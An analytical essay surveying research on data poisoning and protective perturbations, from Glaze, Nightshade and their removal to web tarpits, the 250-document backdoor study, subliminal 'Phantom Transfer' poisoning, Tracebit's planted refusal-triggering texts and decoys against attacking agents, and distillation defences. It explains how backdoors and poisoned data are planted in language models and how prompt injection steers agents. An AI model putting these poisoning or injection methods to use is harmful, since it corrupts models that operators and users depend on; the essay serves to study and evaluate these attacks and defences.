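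Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023) asked more than 1,000 artists to judge their tool, *Glaze*, and 93% rated its protection successful. The protection still scored above 85% when the forger took countermeasures.

In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) got very different results for Glaze and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth. They made forgeries from protected and unprotected copies of 18 works by each of ten artists, and paid online raters to compare the forgeries in pairs. Raters would prefer the forgery from protected art 50% of the time if protection made no difference, and almost never if it worked perfectly.

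Against Glaze, the figure was 30% before the forger tried to remove the protection, while the original evaluation implied at most 10% by the same measure. To get the higher figure, Hönig and colleagues only used a different, widely available training script.

The best removal method tested, Noisy Upscaling, adds random noise to the protected picture and then runs a program that enlarges and sharpens it. Because the program was trained on noisy pictures, it removes the added noise and most of the protection. With this method, the median figure rose above 40% for all three tools. It was about the same for living artists with little work in the generator's original training data (43.5%) as for famous dead ones (42.2%).

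These figures are still below 50%, so the protection usually made the forgeries somewhat worse. Hönig and colleagues say that the best forgeries were indistinguishable from those made from unprotected art, but this depends on a forger who tries four methods and keeps the best result. Real forgers can do that, but the study used the raters' own votes to pick the best result and compared it with a single attempt from unprotected art, which favours the forger. Most of the raters were not artists, because few artists wanted to take part in a study that might discredit the tools, though Hönig and colleagues reply that customers aren't artists either.

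The makers of Glaze responded with version 2.1, which resists the attacks in the study but does nothing for pictures already online, as the second-mover argument predicts. Wang and colleagues soon removed Glaze 2.1's protection from pictures after training on only five or ten unprotected paintings by the same artist, though they tested this on one artist and judged the results by eye.

### Nightshade and the company that scrapes everything

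Glaze protects one artist's style against fine-tuning. Nightshade, from the same research group, is meant to damage the general model that everyone uses. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) starts from the fact that even an enormous training set has few pictures for most words. In LAION-Aesthetic, a collection of 600 million captioned pictures, 92% of nouns each appear with fewer than 0.04% of the pictures. As with the rarely reviewed restaurants, a disruptor has to outweigh only the honest data about its target.

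A Nightshade user attacks the word "dog" by altering truthfully captioned pictures of dogs so that the encoder represents them as cats. A model trained on enough of these pictures draws cats when someone asks for a dog. An attack with plainly mislabelled pictures needed 500 to 1,000 samples, which were easy to filter out. Nightshade needed fewer than 100 to change what Stable Diffusion XL, then the newest version, drew for a word. Attacking 250 words at once left the model unable to draw anything meaningful.

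The number of altered pictures needed depends on how the operator trains. A word found in 0.04% of the LAION-Aesthetic captions still appears with 240,000 pictures, so a hundred altered ones probably matter much more when the operator updates an existing model on a small new batch than when it trains on the whole collection.

Operators can respond in at least two ways. One is to make the encoder less sensitive to small changes. In *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding* (2025), a hardened encoder neutralised Nightshade. Another is to find the altered pictures. For *LightShed* (2025), Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues ran the public tools on their own pictures and trained a network to reproduce only what the tools had added. Subtracting the network's output from a protected picture removes the perturbation. LightShed detected 99.98% of Nightshade pictures with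 no false alarms. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) attributes this success to the regular structure of the perturbations, which are simpler than the pictures they are hidden in.

Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) found in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...* that LightShed failed to clean pictures protected by Mist. They propose a simpler method of giving the protected picture to an ordinary image model with an instruction such as "Denoise this image".

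In one test, they trained a generator on 19 Van Gogh paintings protected by Mist. An automatic classifier put Van Gogh among its top three guesses for 1.3% of the generated pictures. After a public model called FLUX had cleaned the paintings, that rose to 74.6%. However, the classifier's first guess was Van Gogh only 4.1% of the time, and Hönig and colleagues avoided automatic scores because such scores are an unreliable measure of style.

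In another test, 15 people compared generated pictures of cats. They usually thought that pictures made from Mist-protected data cleaned with OpenAI's GPT-4o matched the description better than pictures made from unprotected data. But their comparisons showed no significant difference between pictures made from unprotected data and those made from uncleaned Mist-protected data, so the test doesn't show that Mist was protecting anything.

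### When removal is not worth the trouble

Shan and colleagues concede that Glaze is not a permanent solution. They point out that lawsuits and regulation take years, and that artists who do nothing in the meantime can only accept the copying or take down the work that brings in customers. Scrapers can easily ignore a website's request not to scrape it, and Nightshade's makers want to deter them by making that risky.

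How much this is worth depends on who is copying. A forger who wants one artist's style has about 20 pictures to clean, and running them through an upscaler costs almost nothing. A company that collects hundreds of millions of pictures has to spend much more. Assuming one second per picture, cleaning all 600 million pictures in LAION-Aesthetic would take about 167,000 hours on one graphics processor. Training the first version of Stable Diffusion took about 150,000 hours, so cleaning everything would roughly double the computing bill. Hardening the encoder or cleaning only the flagged pictures should cost far less. Training itself can also become more expensive. According to Dang and colleagues, an earlier method for defeating unlearnable examples increased training on CIFAR-10 from 30 passes through the data to 200.

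A company may delete the pictures it flags as perturbed. *Data Leverage* (2020), which examines how the public can put pressure on technology companies, notes that poisoning then becomes a "data strike", a withdrawal of data. That is enough for an artist who only wanted to be left out of the training set, but not for someone who wanted to damage the model. It also doesn't protect the artist from a forger, who wants that artist's pictures in particular and so has little reason to delete them.

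Both Hönig and Radiya-Dixit warn that a weak tool may be worse than none, because people may post pictures they would otherwise have kept private. Over 95% of the artists surveyed for Glaze posted their work online. About half of those expected to post less or remove work because of AI, and a weak tool might lead them to keep sharing it. The other half would have posted anyway, so partial protection has little downside for them beyond a slight loss of image quality. The LightShed researchers put the combined downloads of Glaze and Nightshade at 8.8 million.

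### Attempts at lasting protection

Protectors can respond to a removal method by designing the next perturbation to withstand it. Pleimling and colleagues tried this with UnGANable, a tool that protects photos of faces from manipulation. They ran their own cleaning model after each step in calculating the perturbation, so that the next step could allow for it. Cleaning still succeeded on 83% of the 17 photos. This was a small test of one tool, but unlike real protectors, the protector in the test knew exactly which removal method the attacker would use.

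Another idea is to stop operators from collecting pairs of original and altered pictures. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues suggest adding a secret random element to each user's alterations, so that an operator who downloads the tool can't reproduce them. They call designing such a tool an open problem, and the tool wouldn't help against an operator who waits. Wang and colleagues suggest that protection services check who owns a picture before altering it.

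Huang, Styborski and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Imperfect Restoration for Data Availability Attack*, try to make the shortcut itself more robust. Self-supervised learning trains a model without labels to recognise that two edited versions of a picture show the same thing. Most unlearnable examples fail against it because the model ignores any perturbation that the edits distort. A blur applied by class survives the edits better, but it spoils the pictures and still leaves the model with about 70% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Huang and colleagues blur each class and then apply a second filter that restores most of the sharpness, leaving a faint trace that differs from class to class.

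This method worked better than eight earlier ones, with and without labels and under five countermeasures. But those countermeasures were general, such as compressing the pictures or mixing them together, and an operator with before-and-after pairs could try a more specific one. The method suits the owner of a whole labelled collection better than a single photographer, who can't blur other people's pictures of horses.

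In *SoK*, a review of 187 papers on keeping knowledge out of models, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) found that protections of this kind are often fragile under common training methods, and that slightly changing a trained model's internal settings can recover knowledge the protection seemed to have withheld. Some researchers have tried to certify protected data by calculating a limit on how accurate a model trained on it can become. The limit applies only to a specified set of models, and an operator's training may produce a model outside that set. Even models within the set can be much more accurate than the certificate suggests.

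A second review, *Adversarial Attacks for Good* by Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), is more hopeful. It argues that protective perturbations have a future because every new generation of models has remained sensitive to changes that people can't see. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues would agree that someone can always find a new perturbation, and they say so about CLIP, but they object that it comes too late for the pictures already posted. Zhang and colleagues also report that researchers have tested most protections only against opponents who adapt little or not at all, so the published success rates mostly apply to these easier opponents.

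### Fake searches and fake clicks

Some people disguise their behaviour instead of their pictures. TrackMeNot, a browser extension that Daniel Howe and Helen Nissenbaum released in 2006, sends fake searches in the background, using phrases from sources such as news feeds. The search engine's record of the user then mixes real and fake searches.

The second-mover argument applies here too, since the search engine keeps the record and can run TrackMeNot itself to collect examples of fake searches. In *On the Privacy of Web Search Based on Query Obfuscation* (2010), Peddinti and Saxena mixed the extension's output with real searches from logs published by the internet company AOL, and trained standard classifiers on a short history of each user's earlier searches. The classifiers identified roughly half of the real searches and hardly ever mistook a fake one for real. That is enough to profile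 someone's interests, though any single embarrassing search had about an even chance of staying hidden. The classifiers did need the earlier history, just as cleaning protected pictures works best with some unprotected ones.

Old searches also lose value faster than old photos. A record of what someone wanted to buy three years ago is little use to an advertiser today, so a disguise that lasts a few months may be enough. Users can change their disguise for future searches, which matters more when the operator depends on recent data.

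AdNauseam, a later extension by Howe, Nissenbaum and the designer Mushon Zer-Aviv, hides advertisements from the user and clicks on them in the background. By default it clicks on most of the advertisements it finds, so the clicks reveal very little about which ones the user likes, and the signal index J is close to 0.

The clicks have an effect only if the advertising network accepts them. Google has a strong reason to filter them out, because advertisers object to paying for fake clicks. AdNauseam's developers tested this with their own accounts on Google's advertising system. MIT Technology Review reported in 2021 that Google charged for many of the clicks, though the company maintained that it catches the vast majority of such activity. The test shows that fake clicks could reach the billing system. It doesn't show that they changed what Google's models learned about the user, because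 a company can charge for a click and still ignore it when building a profile. Google had also removed AdNauseam from the Chrome Web Store in January 2017, which limited the extension without requiring Google to sort real clicks from fake ones.

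## Poisoned web pages and the training of language models

Opponents of AI companies also publish false text for language models to pick up. A web page can affect a chatbot's answers through training or retrieval. In training, the operator collects an enormous number of pages and adjusts the model's parameters until it predicts their text well. In retrieval, the system looks up a few pages when a user asks a question, and the model summarises them. Retrieval can put a page's false claims into an answer within days, but it doesn't change what the model has learned.

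### A death that never happened

In June 2026, DuckDuckGo's search results showed an AI summary with the false claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies caught from his vice president, J.D. Vance. *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died* (Dellinger, 2026) blames this partly on the AI's poor handling of its sources and partly on r/poisonai, a Reddit forum whose members write misinformation for AI models to consume. *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (AdNews, 2026) quotes one of the posts, which dated the death to 7 June 2026 and gave Vance's age as 205.

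DuckDuckGo's search probably found the posts, or pages that repeated them, and the model summarised them. According to AdNews, the model "absorbed" the claim, which suggests that it learned the claim in training, but the dates make that very unlikely. DuckDuckGo uses other companies' models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini. A version of that model dates from March 2026, so its training ended before anyone invented a death in June.

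By August the false answer seemed to have gone. A search company can correct such an error by dropping a page from its results. This doesn't remove a falsehood a model learned in training, although the operator may be able to block the answer.

The forum's posts probably also had more influence because little honest text contradicted them. Few news sites publish articles saying that the president has not died of rabies. False ratings likewise have more effect on a restaurant with few reviews.

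The same posts could still end up in a later model's training data, but they would first have to get through several stages of collection and filtering.

### Mazes and false manuals

Some tools automatically generate false pages for crawlers, the programs that copy web pages in bulk. Nepenthes, a tarpit released in January 2025, answers a crawler with a page full of links to more generated pages, which link to others without end. The text comes from a Markov generator, which picks each word based on which words followed the previous ones in a sample of real writing. It sounds right for a few words at a time but makes no sense. Iocaine, another tarpit from the same month, generates titles, strings of words and links, but no article text.

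Tarpits mainly waste a crawler's time, so they are closer to overload than to poisoning. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran a crawler on their own copy of Iocaine, a tarpit, and on an ordinary site for comparison. The crawler finished the ordinary site after 395 requests. On Iocaine, it still had 5,053 addresses left to visit when the researchers stopped it after 1,500 requests. A crawler can escape a tarpit only by limiting how much it takes from one site.

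Poison Fountain's makers, who want to damage AI systems, designed it to get false material into training data. Futurism reported its launch in January 2026. Participating website owners pass crawlers' requests to a central service, which generates new text or code each time. Most of the text resembles technical documentation, but one exception is a news report about the Fort Worth Astros, a baseball team that doesn't exist. One of the programs saves an empty value when it has data, and tries to save the data when it has none.

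Three of the researchers checked 322 samples of Poison Fountain's output for false facts, misused or invented programming functions, and broken logic. They found at least one defect in 66.5% of the code and 69.6% of the text. They found no defects in the remaining third, which may be as good for training as other text or code of its kind. They audited only Poison Fountain's output, so they give no comparable rate for ordinary code, which also has bugs.

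### From the website to the archive

AI companies don't publish what their crawlers fetch, so Zhang and colleagues looked in Common Crawl, a public web archive that many training datasets draw on. They searched Reddit for addresses where people said they were running such tools, and found eight. Common Crawl had stored generated pages from three of them. Between January and June 2026 it collected 564 distinct documents from those three, with 495 from Nepenthes, 55 from a tarpit built by a blogger, and 14 from Poison Fountain.

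The tools' developers ran all three sites. Of the other five, one blocked AI crawlers, and another assembled its pages in the visitor's browser, so the archive stored those pages without their content. An independent site that used Poison Fountain didn't appear in the archive.

The true total is almost certainly higher than 564, because people may run these tools without mentioning it on Reddit. Common Crawl had also stored 4,353 distinct documents from two sites that the count excludes because they belong to Iocaine's developer.

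### Filters that check form

Before training a model on web pages, operators extract the main text from each page's code, then discard text in other languages and apply rules about features such as punctuation and repetition. They also remove near-duplicates, and some use a classifier trained to recognise good writing. Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the published filters behind three large text datasets, FineWeb, C4 and DCLM-baseline, and measured how much of each kind of text passed them.

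| Text | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM-baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Nepenthes, imitating web pages | 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Nepenthes, imitating books | 5.6% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Iocaine | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Unfiltered web pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Real technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |

Poison Fountain's text passed the FineWeb and C4 filters more often than unfiltered web pages did, but only 28.1% of those web pages were in English. If nearly all the web pages that passed were in English, then about 31% of the English pages passed FineWeb's filters and 54% passed C4's. Poison Fountain's text would then have passed FineWeb's filters much less often than ordinary English pages did, and C4's about as often.

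Even the low figures don't show that the filters recognise false statements. One rule, that most words must contain a letter, removed most of the Poison Fountain text that was filtered out. Technical writing is full of numbers and symbols, and the rule removed real documentation even more often. DCLM-baseline's filters removed nearly everything, including 98.8% of a sample that FineWeb had already accepted. On its own, DCLM-baseline's quality classifier accepted 42.6% of Poison Fountain's text and 11.2% of real English web pages.

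Tarpit pages can also pass FineWeb's filters if they have the right format. The filters passed 69.1% of the pages from the blogger's tarpit. Zhang and colleagues reproduced its format and filled it with their own meaningless text, of which 91.9% passed. Removing the full stops at the ends of paragraphs cut the pass rate to 16.4%, although the text was just as meaningless.

A rebuilt version of the filters used for StarCoder2, an open model that writes programs, passed 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code and 95.0% of real code from the code-sharing site GitHub. Of the audited samples that passed, 65.2% were defective, almost the same share as before filtering. The filters check whether a file looks like a proper program, and nearly all of Poison Fountain's files do.

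However, StarCoder2 takes its code from public repositories, not web pages. The 93.6% therefore describes what would happen if somebody uploaded the code to a site such as GitHub.

Deduplication stops some tarpits but not Poison Fountain. The blogger's tarpit showed the same pages under many addresses, so 179 captures contained only 55 distinct documents. Poison Fountain's 14 captures were all different. Because the service can serve a different page every time, an operator can't find its output by looking for copies of known samples.

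Operators could check the content instead, for example by running the code or looking up the functions it uses. Asking a language model to find the defects was less reliable. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, six models' agreement with the human checkers ranged from 0.16 to 0.57, while the checkers' agreement with one another was 0.92. It may be easier to exclude known sources. The people running all three archived sites had disclosed them publicly, including on Reddit, where AI companies could find them.

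### One page among 443 million

A page captured by Common Crawl doesn't necessarily end up in a training dataset, so Zhang and colleagues searched FineWeb, a dataset built from Common Crawl. It covers the web up to June 2025, before Poison Fountain existed, so of their three sites only Nepenthes could have contributed. Common Crawl had captured 53 Nepenthes pages by then, 36 of them in two monthly crawls. The researchers searched the more than 443 million FineWeb documents that came from those two crawls and found one Nepenthes page.

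That is what the filters would predict. They passed 3.0% of the archived Nepenthes pages, and 3.0% of 36 is about one.

Zhang and colleagues showed that false pages can get into training data, and that a very small number have done so. They didn't train a model on any of this output, so they didn't test whether it makes a model worse. The best-known evidence on that question concerns a different kind of poisoned data.

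### What 250 documents can do

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) examines how much poisoned data it takes to corrupt a language model during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They trained half of these, including all the largest, on 20 tokens (words or word fragments) per parameter, or about 260 billion tokens for a model with 13 billion parameters. They trained the other half, all smaller models, on half or twice as many tokens per parameter to test whether the amount of clean data mattered.

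The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and random tokens. They wanted to create a backdoor that made the model write gibberish whenever it saw the trigger. To test this, they gave the model 300 prompts with and without the trigger and measured the perplexity of its replies, which is high for text that is hard to predict. They counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

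The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on every size of model, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for a 600-million-parameter model but only 0.00016% for the largest one. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker needs to poison a fixed percentage of the data, which would mean millions of documents for a large model.

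One likely reason is that ordinary documents hardly ever contain the trigger, so adding more of them doesn't give the model any evidence against the association. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models need fewer examples to learn something.

The result provides little evidence about whether poisoning can damage a model's general ability, because the attack was designed to leave the model normal without the trigger, and it did. An attacker might try a common word as the trigger, but the model would also learn from thousands of ordinary documents how to continue after that word, and 250 poisoned documents might no longer be enough.

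The poisoned documents also all taught the same behavior. Zhang and colleagues cite the 250-document result as a reason to think Poison Fountain's output could affect models, but that output has no common trigger and makes different mistakes about different subjects. Models also train on correct code and documentation that teach the same skills, which can weaken the effect of the poisoned material. If the generator often makes the same kind of mistake, such as reversing the two branches of a decision, a model might learn to make it too. Nobody has tested this, and there is no reason to expect the threshold to be 250 documents.

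In its own account of the study, Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern for triggers holds for larger models or more complex behaviour, such as writing insecure code. In a separate experiment, Souly and colleagues taught a model to switch from English to German after a trigger, then continued training it on clean data, and the effect slowly weakened. They didn't test whether poison from pretraining survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

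Anthropic also argues that an attacker's main difficulty is getting pages into the training data, because someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make it longer. The company calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the defender acts after the attacker.

### Poison in the comments

An attacker doesn't need to own a website, since many sites publish comments from strangers. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how likely a comment is to end up in training data. They found comment systems on 3.4% of a sample of pages from Common Crawl. In simulations, 71.9% of the comments they inserted survived the extraction of text, and 5.5% of the resulting pages passed the filters of Dolma 3, another public dataset. For a page picked at random, the chance of getting a comment into the dataset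 is therefore

3.4% × 71.9% × 5.5% = 0.13%

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 into the dataset. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to 1 million and consider this feasible with automated posting. Most of the pages would have no comment section, so the attacker would post far fewer comments than that.

Other things make the attack harder than the calculation suggests. In a larger sample, only about 23% of pages with comment systems let people post without an account. Spam filters and moderators would also stop some comments. Graf and colleagues didn't test any of this on real websites, to avoid harming them. They also count a page as poisoned if it contains one malicious comment, and their comments averaged 37.5 words. The documents in the 250-document study averaged 1,680 tokens, which is roughly thirty times as long. It isn't clear that 250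 short comments on otherwise normal pages would have the same effect.

Advertisements were useless for poisoning training data. The researchers found no text adverts in more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl, because adverts load separately after the page.

They then trained small models on comments that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They measured how often the model assigned a higher probability to a sentence with the favoured name in it than to the same sentence with the names swapped. Finally, they gave the models instruction tuning, which is further training on examples of helpful answers, using only unpoisoned data. The table shows the results for their largest model, which had 1.3 billion parameters.

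| Poisoned share of pretraining tokens | Preferred the favoured name | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5% | 51.3% |
| 0.001% | 63.7% | 53.6% |
| 0.01% | 71.2% | 54.6% |
| 0.1% | 71.5% | 54.0% |

Instruction tuning removed most of the effect. Each pair of companies had 20 test items, so the remaining differences of two or three points could easily be due to chance. The smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of the effect at the highest dose, while the largest kept less than 15%. If that trend continues, this kind of poison would have little influence on a commercial chatbot, but commercial models are far larger than any in the test, so the trend may not hold for them.

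Some operators also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. In one test, random characters of the kind that teach a model to write gibberish survived in 1.2% of documents, while plain claims that one company was better survived in 65.3%. Rewriting removes text that looks strange but keeps the meaning of ordinary-looking text, even when it is false.

### Poison that looks like ordinary answers

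In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) describe poisoned training data that contains no false statements. They told a "teacher" model to love a target, such as the United Kingdom, and to answer a large set of everyday questions as briefly as possible. They then deleted every answer that mentioned the target or seemed to favour it. The remaining answers looked harmless. For instance, when asked what an API is, the teacher replied, "A software intermediary."

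The researchers trained other models on these answers, then asked them 50 versions of "Name your favourite...". Models trained on the poisoned answers often named the target, even when a different company had made the model that wrote the answers, whereas models trained on clean answers almost never did. The researchers suspect that models associate subtle patterns of wording with particular subjects, but they haven't identified the patterns.

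They tried 11 defences that filter or alter the training data. One gave a language model an exact description of the attack and its target, and the model removed at most 5.8% of the answers. Another had a model paraphrase every answer. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 Mini named the target after training on the poisoned answers.

| Target | Random 10% of answers removed | Informed filter | Every answer paraphrased |
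|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 66% | 46% | 32% |
| Ronald Reagan | 78% | 68% | 24% |
| Stalin | 59% | 55% | 22% |
| United Kingdom | 36% | 32% | 52% |

Draganov and colleagues call the reductions marginal, which is fair for the filter, but paraphrasing cut the effect by half or more for three of the four targets. A classifier trained on examples of the poison stopped the Stalin attack completely, though not the others. But none of the defences worked reliably, and a real defender would know much less about the attack.

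This attack would be hard to carry out with web pages. It poisons the question-and-answer data that operators use for later training, and in the main experiments every example was poisoned. When the researchers mixed in clean answers, the effect depended on the share of poisoned examples, not their number. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned answers out of 5,000 had about as much effect as one with 4,000 out of 10,000.

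The apparent conflict with the 250-document study may arise because the two attacks train different behaviours. Clean documents contain no evidence about a secret trigger, so adding more of them changes little. A general fondness for the United Kingdom can show in the wording of any answer, so every clean answer helps to train it away. Neither study tested this explanation, but it implies that lowering a model's general ability is harder than planting a trigger, because almost all the other training data builds that ability.

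An operator can also examine the finished model instead of the data. Draganov and colleagues asked poisoned models direct questions such as "What's your favourite thing?" and used another model to judge the replies. The judge flagged something odd in every test of the basic attack, but also in 30% of tests of a clean model. It did much worse when the planted preference appeared only after a trigger, because the questions didn't contain one.

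## Defences in which the defender supplies the data: decoys and altered answers

A defender is better placed when the hostile learner has to request its data from the defender. A hacker exploring a company's network sees only what the company's computers return, and a firm that copies a rival's chatbot by questioning it gets only the answers the rival sends. The perturbation therefore isn't diluted by honest feedback, as it is with ratings or web pages. Unlike an artist, who can't change a protected picture once somebody has copied it, the defender can also change the perturbation from one request to the next and try to send it only to suspects.

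The data still has to look genuine, so Fernandes and colleagues kept their changes small even in a decoy plant, where the defender could invent every signal. Decoy passwords are also much easier to keep away from honest users than altered chatbot answers, because employees have no need to use a decoy password, whereas people trying to copy a chatbot use the same service as its customers.

### Text that makes an attacking agent stop

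An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools in a loop. It issues a command, reads the result and chooses the next command. Criminals and spies now use agents for most stages of real attacks. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an intruder who started with one stolen developer token and had full control of a victim's cloud account in about three hours.

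Companies plant canaries to catch intruders. A canary is a decoy file or password that nobody has a legitimate reason to use, so using it sets off an alarm. In *Context bombs*, a post for the security company Tracebit, Cox (2026) reports that the best agents took a critical action within 14 minutes on average, and that canaries gave defenders a head start of about eight minutes.

In July 2026 Tracebit, which sells canaries, published a way to make them stop the agent as well. The decoy password contains a short hidden text on a subject that the model's safeguards forbid. When the agent reads the password, the text enters the model's input, and the model or the company serving it refuses to continue. Text about dangerous biology stopped the leading Western models, and text about politically sensitive subjects stopped Chinese models run by Chinese providers.

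A text that makes a model refuse when sent as the whole prompt usually fails in the middle of an attack, because the model's input already contains tens of thousands of tokens of other material. Tracebit therefore tried candidate texts on agents doing routine jobs in a small simulated network, discarded most of the texts, and used the rest in a full test.

For that test, described in *Context Bombs* (2026), Tracebit built an Amazon cloud account with about 300 resources and ten possible routes of attack. It gave five models a login with few privileges and told them to gain as much as they could without destroying anything. Some runs used the clean account, and the others used the same account with one added decoy password that contained the text. The table gives the averages over 152 runs.

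| Result | Clean account | With the planted text |
|---|---|---|
| Agent became administrator | 57% | 5% |
| Agent became administrator and left a lasting way back in | 36% | 1% |
| Agent completed at least one attack | 91% | 15% |
| Attacks completed per run | 1.53 | 0.16 |

Claude Opus 4.8 was the most successful attacker in the clean account, where it gained administrator access in 93% of runs. It gained that access in none of its runs when the text was present. Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model, was the least affected, but it still completed an attack in only 22% of runs with the text, down from 80% without it.

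If Tracebit divided the runs evenly, each model had about 15 in each condition. An agent that succeeds 18% of the time would fail 15 times in a row about once in 20, so a count of zero doesn't establish that a model never succeeds. The comparison also changes two things at once, since the clean account had no decoy of any kind. The decoy alone probably explains little of the difference, because in a later Tracebit test agents reached an objective in 70 of 71 runs in an account with ordinary canaries.

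### Attackers who remove the safeguards

The method's main limit, as the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) points out in *Prompt Injections for Defense*, is that it works only against agents that have safeguards. He expects more attackers to run models without safeguards on their own computers. *Countering Autonomous Cyber Threats* (2024) had already advised defenders not to rely on triggering refusals, because an attacker can download a model and remove its safeguards. Tracebit has not yet tested such models.

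A reader of Schneier's post predicted that attackers would notice the stopped sessions in their logs and add a filter. Tracebit has published its texts, so those should be easy to filter out, but the defender can replace them at any time.

The text could also stop a company's own agents. Tracebit suggests choosing a text that affects models the company doesn't use. It also argues that an attacking agent tends to list and open every password, while an agent repairing a fault opens only the one it needs.

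### Decoys that mislead

Other traps don't depend on a refusal. *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (2024) describes Mantis, a system of fake services with deliberate weaknesses. Mantis sends misleading instructions only after an agent has broken in through one of these weaknesses, so honest visitors never see them. The developers also found that an agent was easier to steer once it had made some progress with its attack.

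*Cloak, Honey, Trap*, by Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, combines several tricks, including misdirection that hides real assets, false credentials that expose an intruder, and endless loops. *AgentTrap* (2026) goes further by adapting each false response to what the agent has just done. Its developers tested it on eight agents, using a web application with one real weakness and a separate decoy.

Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay*, published in October 2026, is the largest test so far. It covered nine kinds of trap and seven models in 773 runs of up to two hours. This time the comparison account also contained ordinary canaries, so the difference between the accounts came from the traps.

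One trap was a false security report that labelled the real targets as decoys. Without it, four of the models reached an objective in 39 of 40 runs. When the report was the only trap, they did so in 2 of 40, and some agents stopped early and left real weaknesses untouched. Another trap drew agents into cracking encrypted files. It delayed GLM's first success from 4 minutes to 31, but GLM still succeeded in all ten runs. Such a delay is useful only if somebody responds to the alarm in the meantime.

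Agents reached an objective in 13 of 70 runs with all nine traps in place, compared with 70 of 71 without them. Tracebit also reports that each objective cost the attacker 23 times as much. Most of that increase comes from agents completing fewer objectives, since average spending per run rose only 1.6 to 3.9 times, depending on the model.

The results varied widely between models. OpenAI's Astra still reached an objective in 8 of 10 runs against all nine traps, though its average run lasted 81 minutes instead of 9. Claude Opus succeeded in 3 of 10 runs. If its true success rate is 30% and attempts are independent, an attacker who makes ten attempts has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once, although each attempt may also set off an alarm. Tracebit says more capable models are harder to deceive, and it expects its findings to end up in future models' training data.

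Attackers can also tell their agents what to look for. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) cites an attack agent that recognised open-source decoy systems in 97% of cases when its prompt listed the clues, and in 19% when it didn't. Anyone can study an open-source decoy, so a private one may be harder to spot. Suspicion also hinders the attacker. Cox reports that agents warned about possible deception were much less likely to do the worst damage, and the false security report worked by making agents suspicious of real targets.

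### A lost session or a worse model

Most of these defences do not disrupt learning in the usual sense. A text that triggers a refusal ends one session but leaves the model unchanged, and in this respect it resembles jamming.

The false security report comes closer to disrupting learning, because it corrupts the picture of the network that the agent builds during a session and uses to choose its next steps. This learning happens within a single session, so the error normally disappears at the end unless the agent has saved notes. The attacker loses time and perhaps an opportunity, but the model is as capable as before. A future model trained on records of such traps is more likely to learn to recognise them than to become worse at hacking.

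### Copying a model by questioning it

In distillation, a company copies a chatbot by training a "student" model on the answers of the stronger "teacher" model, so the chatbot's owner, the defender, supplies the training data. The company sends the teacher thousands or millions of questions, stores the replies, and trains the student to produce similar ones. The teacher's reasoning trace, its step-by-step working on a problem, is especially valuable because the student can learn the method as well as the result.

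AI companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but they object when rivals distil them without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these. In September 2026 three US agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), accused six Chinese companies of copying American models on an industrial scale.

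### Wrong answers for everyone

The simplest countermeasure is to give some wrong answers. *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) tested this with Alibaba's Qwen3-14B as the teacher and the smaller Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the student. The student trained on the teacher's answers to 10,000 questions about mathematics, programming and general subjects. Jiang replaced a random 5%, 15% or 30% of the answers with convincing wrong ones that the teacher wrote on request. In another condition, Jiang deleted the reasoning and left only the final answer.

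| Change to the answers | Copy's maths score | Copy's programming score | Copy's conversation score (out of 10) | Maths score of the service customers use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 91.5% | 8.20 | 78.4% |
| 5% wrong | 66.6% | 91.5% | 7.84 | 75.4% |
| 15% wrong | 65.6% | 89.0% | 7.75 | 68.4% |
| 30% wrong | 66.6% | 93.9% | 7.63 | 60.0% |
| Reasoning deleted | 31.4% | 93.9% | 7.74 | 12.6% |

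Corrupting 30% of the answers lowered the copy's maths score by about 1 point and the maths score of the answers customers received by 18, which left the copy better at maths than the service it had copied. The maths test has 500 problems, so chance alone can move a score by two or three points, and there is no sign in the experiment that wrong answers harmed the copy's maths or programming. They did steadily lower its conversation score, but by at most 0.57.

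Undirected corruption is a particularly bad defence here. Its errors differ from one another, so they partly cancel out over thousands of answers, as random clicks do, but a customer who needs only one answer can't average out the error.

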